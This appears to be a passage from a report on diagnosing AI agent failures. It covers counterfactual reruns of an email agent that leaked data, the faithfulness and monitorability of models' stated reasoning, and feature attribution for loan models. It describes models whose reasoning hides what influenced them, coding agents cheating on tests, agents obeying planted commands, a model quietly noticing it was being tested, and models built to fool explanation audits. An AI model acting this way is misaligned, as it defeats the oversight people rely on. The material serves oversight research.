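The control is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from a random step without correcting anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

The 13 models tested in October 2026 scored between 32.3 and 51.3 percentage points. Grok 4.7 scored highest, but the differences were too small to rank the models reliably, and every model left the same 5 of the 62 failures unrepaired. The best current models can therefore find a working correction for about half of these failures, which makes them far more useful than the 2025 scores suggest.

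A company would face a harder task, because it doesn't know which runs failed. Naagarajan and Streif set their failure detector to wrongly flag up to 10% of good runs. If the email agent leaks something in 30 of its 100,000 monthly runs, this setting could produce about 10,000 false alarms a month. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first.

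One of the failed runs in ReplayRCA also shows why labeling a single step as the cause can mislead. An agent had to email a customer about compensation for late deliveries, and the email was missing or incomplete. Replacing the email led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the control. Nine steps earlier, making the agent look up an order led to success in three out of five, compared with none for the control. A test that accepts only one step as correct would have counted one of these corrections as wrong. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a step where a correction works need not be the earliest cause of the failure.

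### Why the order of events does not settle the cause

In the email agent's trace, the model received the delivery service's reply just before it wrote the draft. The standing rules, the employee's request and the customer records were also in its context. The order of events rules out anything after the draft as a cause, but it doesn't show which earlier inputs affected the draft.

The most noticeable event may also be a late symptom of an earlier error. In one run that Barke and colleagues examined, an agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned its work around the missing file. AgentRx identified a safety block at step 51 as the cause, but the block was a consequence of the earlier mistake. Shah (2026) observes in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. In the email case, the mail program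 only sent what the model had already written.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished run. They want researchers to restore the agent to a point partway through the run, change one thing in the history it sees, and let it continue. The definition of a decisive error in Who&When already describes such an experiment, but the experts who labelled the runs had to imagine its result.

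Rerunning a whole task can produce a different result for unrelated reasons, so *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the earlier steps fixed, changes only the context for one decision and compares several samples of what the model does next. *CausalFlow* (2026) also re-executes the later steps when software can run them, and otherwise predicts the outcome. A prediction is weaker evidence than re-execution because it is another judgement about what would have happened.

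### Rerunning the email agent

Suppose the context for the leaked draft included an old guidance document with instructions for staff to quote a customer's full account details in replies about deliveries. The company suspects that this document caused the leak. To test this, it runs the model 20 times on the stored context and 20 times on the same context without the document, without sending any of the drafts.

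| Context | Drafts | Drafts that disclose account details | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the document | 20 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Without the document | 20 | 2 | 0.1 |

The difference is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. With so few drafts, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. But if the document had no effect, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand such experiments. The company has found a cause in its workflow without looking inside the model and can fix the problem by removing the document.

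The company can also estimate the probability that the original leak depended on the document. Without the document, 2 drafts in 20 still disclose something, so at most 2 of the 14 leaks would have happened anyway. If these rates are accurate, at least 12 of the 14, or 86%, depended on the document, and the original leak was probably one of them.

Removing the document also shortened the context, which might itself explain the difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe several kinds of change that can help to test such alternative explanations. The company could replace the document with harmless text of the same length, or correct only the misleading sentence. It could also add the document to a run that went well and see whether leaks begin.

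Another option is to keep the words the same but change their apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own earlier thoughts and presented them as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. If the source has a similar effect on the email agent, labelling the document as out of date might prevent many of the leaks.

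### What the difference leaves unexplained

The result doesn't show how the document affected the model. The model may have treated it as an instruction, copied an example from it or taken it for current company policy. Any of these could produce a difference of 0.6. The company might learn more from the model's stated reasoning, if that reasoning is available and faithful.

The result also doesn't show that the document was the only cause, since the model couldn't have disclosed account details that the helper agent hadn't fetched. Suppose the leak rate is 0.7 when both the document and the account details are present, and 0.1 if either is missing. Removing either one lowers the rate by 0.6. Removing both also lowers it by 0.6, rather than the 1.2 that adding the two effects would give.

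Shah handles this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's effect over every possible order of adding the factors. Here, whichever factor comes first adds nothing and the second adds 0.6, so each gets 0.3. In a test on an artificial system with a known answer, Shah's program scored two interacting steps at 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step at about zero. These values divide the effect among the factors but don't assign blame. The company would have to consider each person's duties to decide whether to criticise the one who left the old document in place or the one who gave the helper agent too much access.

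The experiment doesn't identify what caused the two leaks that happened without the document. The figure of 0.6 applies only to this context and this version of the model. For a different customer's question, the same document might have no effect.

### What can spoil a rerun

The lender needs to run its loan model only once to test each change, because the same inputs always give the same score. A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs with identical contexts can differ. The company therefore has to compare rates over many runs.

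Turning off this random choice doesn't guarantee identical text. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Providers process several customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order of addition. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the numbers can affect which one the model writes, and the rest of the text may then change too. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying batch sizes as the main reason for such differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact repetition may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers.

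These small differences don't invalidate a comparison of rates as long as they affect both groups of runs equally. A change of model between the two groups would be much worse, because the company might mistake the effect of the new model for the effect of the document. Alternating runs with and without the document reduces this risk.

Outside services change as well. If the company asks the delivery service about the parcel again, the service may report that the parcel has arrived, and the agent will write a different email. The company can play back the stored reply instead, but if the rerun continues for several steps, the agent may send a request that wasn't in the original run, so there will be no stored reply to it.

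A saved copy of an agent's environment can also be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original. The experiment didn't involve a language model, so it doesn't show how much such gaps would change an agent's behaviour.

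The company should therefore compare its reruns with the original run as well as with one another. If none of the 20 drafts with the document had disclosed anything, the original leak might have been a rare accident, or the stored context might be missing something.

### What to store for a rerun

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, recommend recording how software assembled the context, including what it retrieved and how it filtered and summarised the material. An investigator can then reconstruct what the agent could have known at a given moment, even if the model wouldn't produce the same answer again. Rerunning the agent requires additional information as well as this record.

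| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The full context of each model call, including the standing rules and the list of tools | The company can't remove one document and keep everything else the same |
| The version of the model that answered, and its settings | The rerun may test a different model |
| Every tool's reply | Today's reply may differ from the original one |
| The text that went into any summary, and the version of the program that wrote it | Nobody can check what the summary left out |
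| The state of databases and random-number generators | Later steps may start from different conditions |

A default OpenTelemetry trace omits the context and the tools' replies, so the company couldn't use it for this experiment.

The company can't edit any earlier reasoning that the provider supplied only in encrypted form. The provider may also have retired the model. The company could then test the document on a newer model to see whether it is still dangerous, but the result wouldn't show what caused the original leak. A company that runs an open-weight model can avoid losing the model by keeping its files.

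## Whether a model's stated reasoning shows why it acted

The reruns in the email case identified an old guidance document as a cause of the leak, but they couldn't show how the model interpreted it. Investigators will naturally look for that in the text the model wrote before its draft. The Five Eyes agencies and the Singapore Consensus both call for logging this stated reasoning.

Suppose the company has the text, and it contains the sentence "The recipient is authorised." How a model comes to write such a sentence determines whether the company can safely conclude that the model sent the email because it believed this.

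### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time. It chooses each token by passing all the text so far through a fixed series of layers, which are stages of arithmetic. A reasoning model writes out its working before its answer, so the working is part of the text it processes when answering and can change the answer.

On hard tasks, a model may need to write out its reasoning. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), information in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text at some point, much as most people need paper for long multiplication.

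But the layers also do a great deal of computation that never appears in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a memorised pattern for sums of roughly that size with other addition features. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In another example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct figure of 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

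Training does little to close this gap. Developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer, so its written reasoning develops into whatever helps it reach a good one. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) compare this reasoning to the numbers inside the model, which training also shapes only as a means to the output. The reasoning looks like a full account because it is in words, but this training doesn't reward the model for mentioning every document that affected its draft.

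Barez and colleagues call stated reasoning faithful if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the steps include all the causes that mattered. They suggest a simple check for whether the answer depends on a statement, which is to replace the statement with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, they treat the statement as irrelevant.

### Planting a hint

Completeness is harder to check, because nobody has a list of everything that affected an answer. Researchers therefore add one influence themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

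Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, they arranged multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B when it was wrong. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and their detailed arguments for the wrong answers never mentioned the pattern.

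Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025; summarised in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026), Chen and colleagues tested two models specially trained to reason. They added six kinds of hint to exam-style questions and counted only the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

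Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The five hints that consisted of added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them.

| What the hint told the model | Share of changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
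| Tags attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models' stated reasoning was most likely to mention hints that involved breaking a rule, such as the stolen answer key, and least likely to mention influences common in office work, such as an expert's opinion or an earlier decision. The old guidance document in the email case is more like the professor's opinion than the stolen answer key.

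Faithfulness rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its rate. The figures depend heavily on the marking method. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for keywords, gave an average of 82.6% and raised one model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hints and the marking method.

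The most useful comparison for a deployer may be between a model's written reasoning and its final answer. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer about 28.6%. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its reasoning and none of its final answers, so a company that kept only those answers would have missed every mention.

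### Whether leaving something out is misleading

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful, although any short text about a huge parallel computation has to leave things out. On multi-step questions, they found that much of the reasoning classed as unfaithful by hint tests was faithful by other measures, more than half of it for some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when the researchers allowed more computation per question.

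This is a fair defence of the models, but it is less help to the company, which wants to know about one particular influence. If the reasoning leaves out the document that caused the leak, the company will look for the cause in the wrong place, whatever it calls the omission.

The problem also arises when researchers haven't planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for it with ordinary questions, for instance by asking a model a question and its opposite. If a model answered yes to both "Is this recipient authorised?" and "Is this recipient unauthorised?", with a different argument each time, at least one argument would be a rationalisation. Models trained to reason did better than others in this study, but their stated reasoning still wasn't entirely faithful.

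All these tests work because the researchers have something to compare the reasoning with. The company has only one run and the reasoning the model wrote during it. To find out whether that reasoning left out the guidance document's influence, the company would have to rerun the agent without the document, and that experiment would reveal the influence even if the model had written no reasoning.

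### An explanation or a warning

Barez and colleagues conclude that a model's stated reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and they worry that people already treat it as an explanation. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used stated reasoning presented it as a way to interpret a model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems. In one of their examples, a self-driving car's vision system mistakes a cyclist for a static sign, but its stated reasoning is that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed that reasoning would try to fix the wrong fault.

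Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agree that the text is incomplete but argue that it can still help people catch misconduct. Models that exploit a flaw in a test or obey a planted command often write that they are doing so. One example the researchers give is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". If the email agent wrote something similar about the delivery service's reply, monitoring software could hold the email until a person had read it.

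In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this on coding agents that cheated. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only their actions and outputs, and an older, weaker model was good enough to serve as the monitor.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might reveal what it is doing. The task may be too hard to do without writing out the steps, or the model may simply tend to write them out. They point out that hint tests typically use simple questions and don't distinguish the two. A model can accept a professor's suggested answer without working through the problem, so its failure to mention the suggestion doesn't prove that it could plan a complicated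 fraud without writing out the steps. But forwarding a customer's details to the wrong person takes no planning either, so the company in the email case can rely only on the model's tendency to write out its steps, which is the weaker of the two reasons.

Mistakes are also more acceptable when a model's reasoning is used to raise an alarm than when it is used to explain what the model did. If a monitor stops a harmless email, an employee loses a minute. OpenAI found that monitors wrongly flagged runs because the reasoning contained a shortcut that the model had tried and then undone. Such errors are acceptable in an alarm, but it would be unjust to treat the same text as proof of what the agent did.

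Reasoning that doesn't mention an influence is much weaker evidence than reasoning that does. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that a planted command affected the draft, and the reasoning doesn't mention one. If the model's reasoning mentions such influences 70% of the time, and never mentions one that had no effect, the chance falls to 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%. If it mentions them only 40% of the time, the chance is still about 38%. The company doesn't know its agent's rate, and results from exam questions may not apply to office work.

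Neither figure is enough to prove why a decision was made. If a lender replaced its loan model with a language model and sent each refused applicant the stated reasoning, an applicant might be told that her card debt was the reason when her postcode had been the decisive factor. The explanation would be clear and polite, but it would still fail the Court of Justice's requirement to describe the procedure and principles actually applied.

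### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a reader can learn from it what they need to know about the model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the text for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the output). It treats faithfulness separately. A text can be legible and contain every step of a good argument even if the model did not use that argument to reach its answer.

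Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a broader way of measuring monitorability in December 2025, and the company now reports such tests for new models. In some tests, a monitor has to detect that the model did something wrong. Others are a new form of hint test, in which the monitor has to detect that a change to the input affected the answer. The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

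OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower scores for monitors that read Astra's reasoning than for those that read the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In those two, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On the health questions, Astra's final answers cited the influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

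The UK's AISI found another reason for the decline. Without writing any working, Astra had a 50% success rate on competition mathematics problems with a time rating of about 31 minutes. Sol had the same success rate on problems rated at under 4 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the result holds, far fewer tasks now require the model to write down its steps.

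Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitorability might not last, because developers might train models to write shorter or more presentable reasoning, or build models that do more of their thinking without words. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the reasoning is "progressively diminishing". He says this is because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool calls that developers have to supervise, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without it. OpenAI had recently presented models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

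*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, disputes OpenAI's view that the decline comes from greater intelligence. It argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend and notes that Astra uses some recurrent depth, a design that lets a model compute more before it writes the next word. OpenAI believes this had little effect. The cause matters because a developer can reverse a design choice more easily than it can give up a more capable model.

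### Training a model to reveal more

Anwar and colleagues show that training can undo some of the damage. They reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. For each prompt, they collect several pairs of reasoning and output, then compare how likely an output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is on average after all the reasoning texts in the group:

reward = log P(output | own reasoning) − log(average of P(output | each reasoning text))

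They also divide this by the output's length. For example, suppose an email has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other texts. The average is 0.3, so the reward before that division is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the email were equally likely after all four texts, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning would not help anyone predict the email.

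In one experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which lowered its score for coverage and legibility on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. They also report that these gains accompany greater faithfulness, but the reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The sentence "The recipient is authorised" might predict very well that the agent will send the email, even if a planted command caused both the sentence and the sending.

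### Summaries in place of the text

Most of these results concern the raw reasoning, which the largest providers don't give to deployers who rent their models. Pachocki explains that OpenAI has hidden it from users since its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to train the text to look good, and secondarily to prevent other companies from copying the model. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger in showing users the reasoning, but don't recommend for or against it. Hiding the reasoning to keep it informative for the provider therefore leaves the deployer with less to read.

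When a second model summarises the reasoning, it may leave out reasons the first model stated. The first model might write that it is including the account details because the guidance document requires them, and the summariser might reduce this to "preparing a complete reply". If the summary doesn't mention the document, the company can't tell whether the first model or the summariser left it out.

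The summary may also be missing. When AISI tested Astra through the interface customers use, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's system card notes that if this also happens in ordinary use, it could undermine monitoring that depends on the summaries.

### "The recipient is authorised"

The sentence in the email agent's log could support several different claims, and it is much better evidence for some than for others.

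| Claim | What the sentence contributes | What would confirm the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote this before sending | Good evidence, if the log holds the raw text and nobody has altered it | The provider's own copy |
| The agent checked the recipient's status | Very little, since a model can write this without checking | An earlier tool call to the list of approved recipients, with its result |
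| The recipient was authorised | Little, since the model may have copied a false statement | The list as it stood at that time |
| An employee approved the email | None | A permission from a separate server that names the recipient and the message |
| The model sent the email because of this belief | A hypothesis worth testing | Reruns in which the recipient's status changes and everything else stays the same |

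Four of these claims are about ordinary facts, which the company can check against its records. The sentence still helps investigators decide what to check. If the log contains no lookup before the sentence, the model either took the recipient's status from something already in its context or made it up.

The last claim needs an experiment. If the company uses an open-weight model, it can change the sentence to "The recipient is not authorised" and run the model from that point 20 times. If the agent still sends the email in 19 of those runs, the sentence made little or no difference, and the company shouldn't give it as the reason. A company that has only encrypted reasoning can't edit the sentence, but it can remove the recipient from the approved list in the stored context and see whether the agent still sends the email.

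Suppose instead that the agent sends the email in only 2 of the 20 runs. The decision depended on the sentence, so the company has to find out why the model wrote it. The company could remove the delivery service's reply from the context and rerun the model from the beginning. If the model no longer writes the sentence, it probably got the idea from that reply, and the company should search the reply for a planted claim that the recipient was authorised.

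## Explanations computed from the model

A model generates its stated reasoning as text, and that text can leave out whatever produced the email agent's draft. Software can instead calculate an explanation from the model itself, either by changing the inputs and comparing the outputs or by analysing the numbers inside the model. A lender may not need this calculation if its model is simple enough for a person to follow.

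### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

The lender's log shows an applicant's income, her postcode and the refusal, but not how much each input contributed. Feature attribution methods give each input, or feature, a number for its share of the result. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. For a loan model, the features correspond to the players and the change in the prediction corresponds to the winnings.

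Suppose a version of the loan model uses only income and postcode and returns a probability of approval.

| Features known | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.40 |
| Postcode only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.20 |

The two features together lower the probability by 0.30. To find income's share, the software adds the features in both possible orders. If income comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10. If it comes after postcode, it lowers the probability from 0.45 to 0.20, a change of −0.25. The average is −0.175. Postcode contributes −0.05 if it comes first and −0.20 if it comes after income, for an average of −0.125. The two averages add up to −0.30.

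For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of features that doesn't include *i*, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the prediction when only those features are known. The sum covers every such set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*, which is one half for each set in the loan example. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so a model with 20 features has more than a million. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that work for certain kinds of model.

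With these values, the lender can tell the applicant that her income counted against her somewhat more than her postcode did. The lender also learns that the postcode mattered, which should worry it because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. But the values don't show how the features combined. On its own, income lowers the probability by 0.10, and postcode lowers it by 0.05. The other 0.15 of the drop comes from the combination of the two, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between them.

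A loan model can't run with a blank for income, so to treat income as unknown, the software usually fills in the incomes of many past applicants and averages the predictions. Suppose the model ignores postcode, and the applicant lives in a poor area. If the software draws incomes from all past applicants, postcode gets a value of zero. If it draws them only from people in her postcode, most of whom earn little, the average prediction falls and postcode gets a negative value. A lender that wants to describe its model should draw from everybody, because drawing from her neighbours measures what her postcode suggests about her income.

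### When methods disagree

Other methods divide the same prediction differently. Two simple ones appear next to the Shapley values below.

| Method | Income | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with neither feature and add one | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Start with both features and take one away | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Shapley values | −0.175 | −0.125 | −0.30 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the real change, which is one reason people like them. All three methods rank income first here, but with more features the rankings can differ too. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they came across conflicting explanations in their day-to-day work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) says that practitioners then have little concrete evidence about which explanation,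 if any, to trust.

That paper gives developers a way to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. This could keep a lender from sending out whichever reason its software happened to compute, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

A dishonest lender could exploit the methods' weaknesses. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes models that discriminated by race when they scored real people. LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, test a model on artificial combinations of inputs. The models were built to recognise these combinations and score them by a harmless feature, so the explanations often pointed to that feature instead of race. To detect this, an auditor needs the model itself, or at least the scores it gave real applicants, as well as the lender's explanations.

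### What an attribution cannot show

A value of −0.175 for income doesn't imply that a slightly higher income would have helped, though an applicant will naturally assume it does. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods with two properties: the values add up to the change in the prediction, and if a model is the sum of two others, its values are the sum of theirs. Shapley values have both properties.

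The reason is easiest to see with a model that uses only income. Income's Shapley value is then the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction for all applicants. Suppose two models both give an applicant with an income of €31,000 a probability of 0.325, and their predictions average 0.50 across all applicants.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at €31,000 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
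| Average probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value for income | −0.175 | −0.175 |
| Probability at €33,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

An extra €2,000 would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B, but the attribution is the same for both. Someone who saw only the attribution could do no better than guess at random which model produced it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for almost any behaviour near the applicant's case, some model behaves that way and still has the same attribution.

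The proof shows that such models exist if the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks are, but not that they are common. Few lenders would release a model in which earning more hurts an applicant, and a lender can build its model so that this can't happen. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds a different problem that affects even very simple models. If several features are correlated and work together, no set of separate values can describe them correctly. The paper proposes giving one value to the whole group. For example, the lender might report a single value for income, job type and length of employment, but the applicant wouldn't then know which of the three to dispute.

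The lender can avoid guessing by running the model at €33,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test once somebody has decided exactly what they want to know. Attribution is more useful before then, when the lender has 50 features and needs to choose which to test.

### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining opaque models at all when the stakes are high, because an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every case, the lender could use it instead of the model. So the explanation must be wrong for some applicants, and nobody knows which. Her argument is strongest against explanations that try to imitate the model. A Shapley value is a correct calculation about the model, and the danger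 is that people read too much into it.

Rudin's alternative is a model that people can follow directly. For example, the lender could have used a points scorecard to refuse the applicant who scored 612 when she needed 640.

| Item | Applicant's details | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 600 |
| Income | €31,000 | +47 |
| Card debt | €6,500 | −29 |
| Late payments | Two | −6 |
| Total | | 612 |

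If the card deducts nothing for a debt of €4,000, she can work out that she would have scored 641 with that debt. The lender doesn't have to choose an explanation method, and she can check the arithmetic. But the scorecard doesn't show why it deducts 29 points for a debt of €6,500. That deduction depends on how past borrowers with similar debts behaved. A scorecard with 200 lines would also be unreadable.

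Rudin considers it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate when the data are in tables with meaningful columns, as lenders' data are. One example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending and that may take in more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

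Readability can also reveal errors. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a readable model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. But the readable model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients could have died. Doctors could see the error in the model's graphs and remove it, whereas in an opaque model it might have gone unnoticed.

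Credit scoring gives some evidence on the other side. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, compared 41 methods on eight sets of loan data. Several were significantly more accurate than logistic regression, the readable method most lenders used. Even a small improvement can be worth a lot of money to a large bank, and it spares some good borrowers a refusal. So a lender can't assume that a readable model will be just as accurate, but it can build both kinds, measure the difference on its own data, and decide whether the extra accuracy justifies the trouble of explaining the opaque one. Durán and Jongsma's argument that tested reliability can justify relying on an opaque system would support choosing the more accurate model, but a refused applicant still wouldn't have the reasons for her refusal.

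This choice isn't available for the email agent. A loan model turns a few columns of numbers into one number, but the agent takes thousands of words in any order and writes new ones, and nobody knows how to build a readable model that can do that. Rudin's argument depends on inputs that already mean something, such as income, while a language model's inputs are word fragments whose meaning depends on the rest of the text.

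A company can still keep some of the agent's decisions readable. It could let the language model write the draft and have a short list of rules decide whether to send it. A lender could have a language model copy figures from payslips, then use a scorecard to make the decision. Anybody could follow how the scorecard works, but not how the model copied the figures, so if the model misread a payslip, the reason given for the decision would be clear but wrong.

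### Tracing the computation inside a language model

The reruns in the email case couldn't show whether the model treated the old guidance document as an instruction, an example to copy or the company's current policy. Each possibility might involve a different computation inside the model, so researchers have tried to trace these computations.

A single artificial neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a "replacement model" trained to approximate the neurons' output with 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that usually corresponds to one concept, such as Texas or the end of a rhyme. For a given prompt, software graphs which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, then removes the unimportant ones. A person groups and labels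 the rest.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph had features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals. Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible graph alone, because changing the supposed cause changed the answer as predicted.

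The same research showed that Claude added 36 and 59 by one method but described a different one. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other added only the last digits, 6 and 9, which gave a final digit of 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

Claude's answer was right, and the carrying method it described is a correct way to add, so a reader who had only the text would have no reason to doubt the explanation. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to describe arithmetic from people's written explanations, but developed its own way of doing arithmetic because that helped it predict numbers. Similarly, a model that does office work could learn from training text that careful employees mention checking the recipient, and learn separately when to send an email.

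Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even in those cases, the explanations capture only a small fraction of what happened in the model. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another, without explaining them. In the email case, the choice of which document to draw on may depend on those patterns. Anthropic said in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and the email agent's second model call took in 9,400 tokens.

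### Newer tools and a change of aims

Since then, researchers have developed quicker tools that give less complete answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal numbers in words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have kept much of their information. Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

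The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so they could include invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods, and an investigator would have to do the same.

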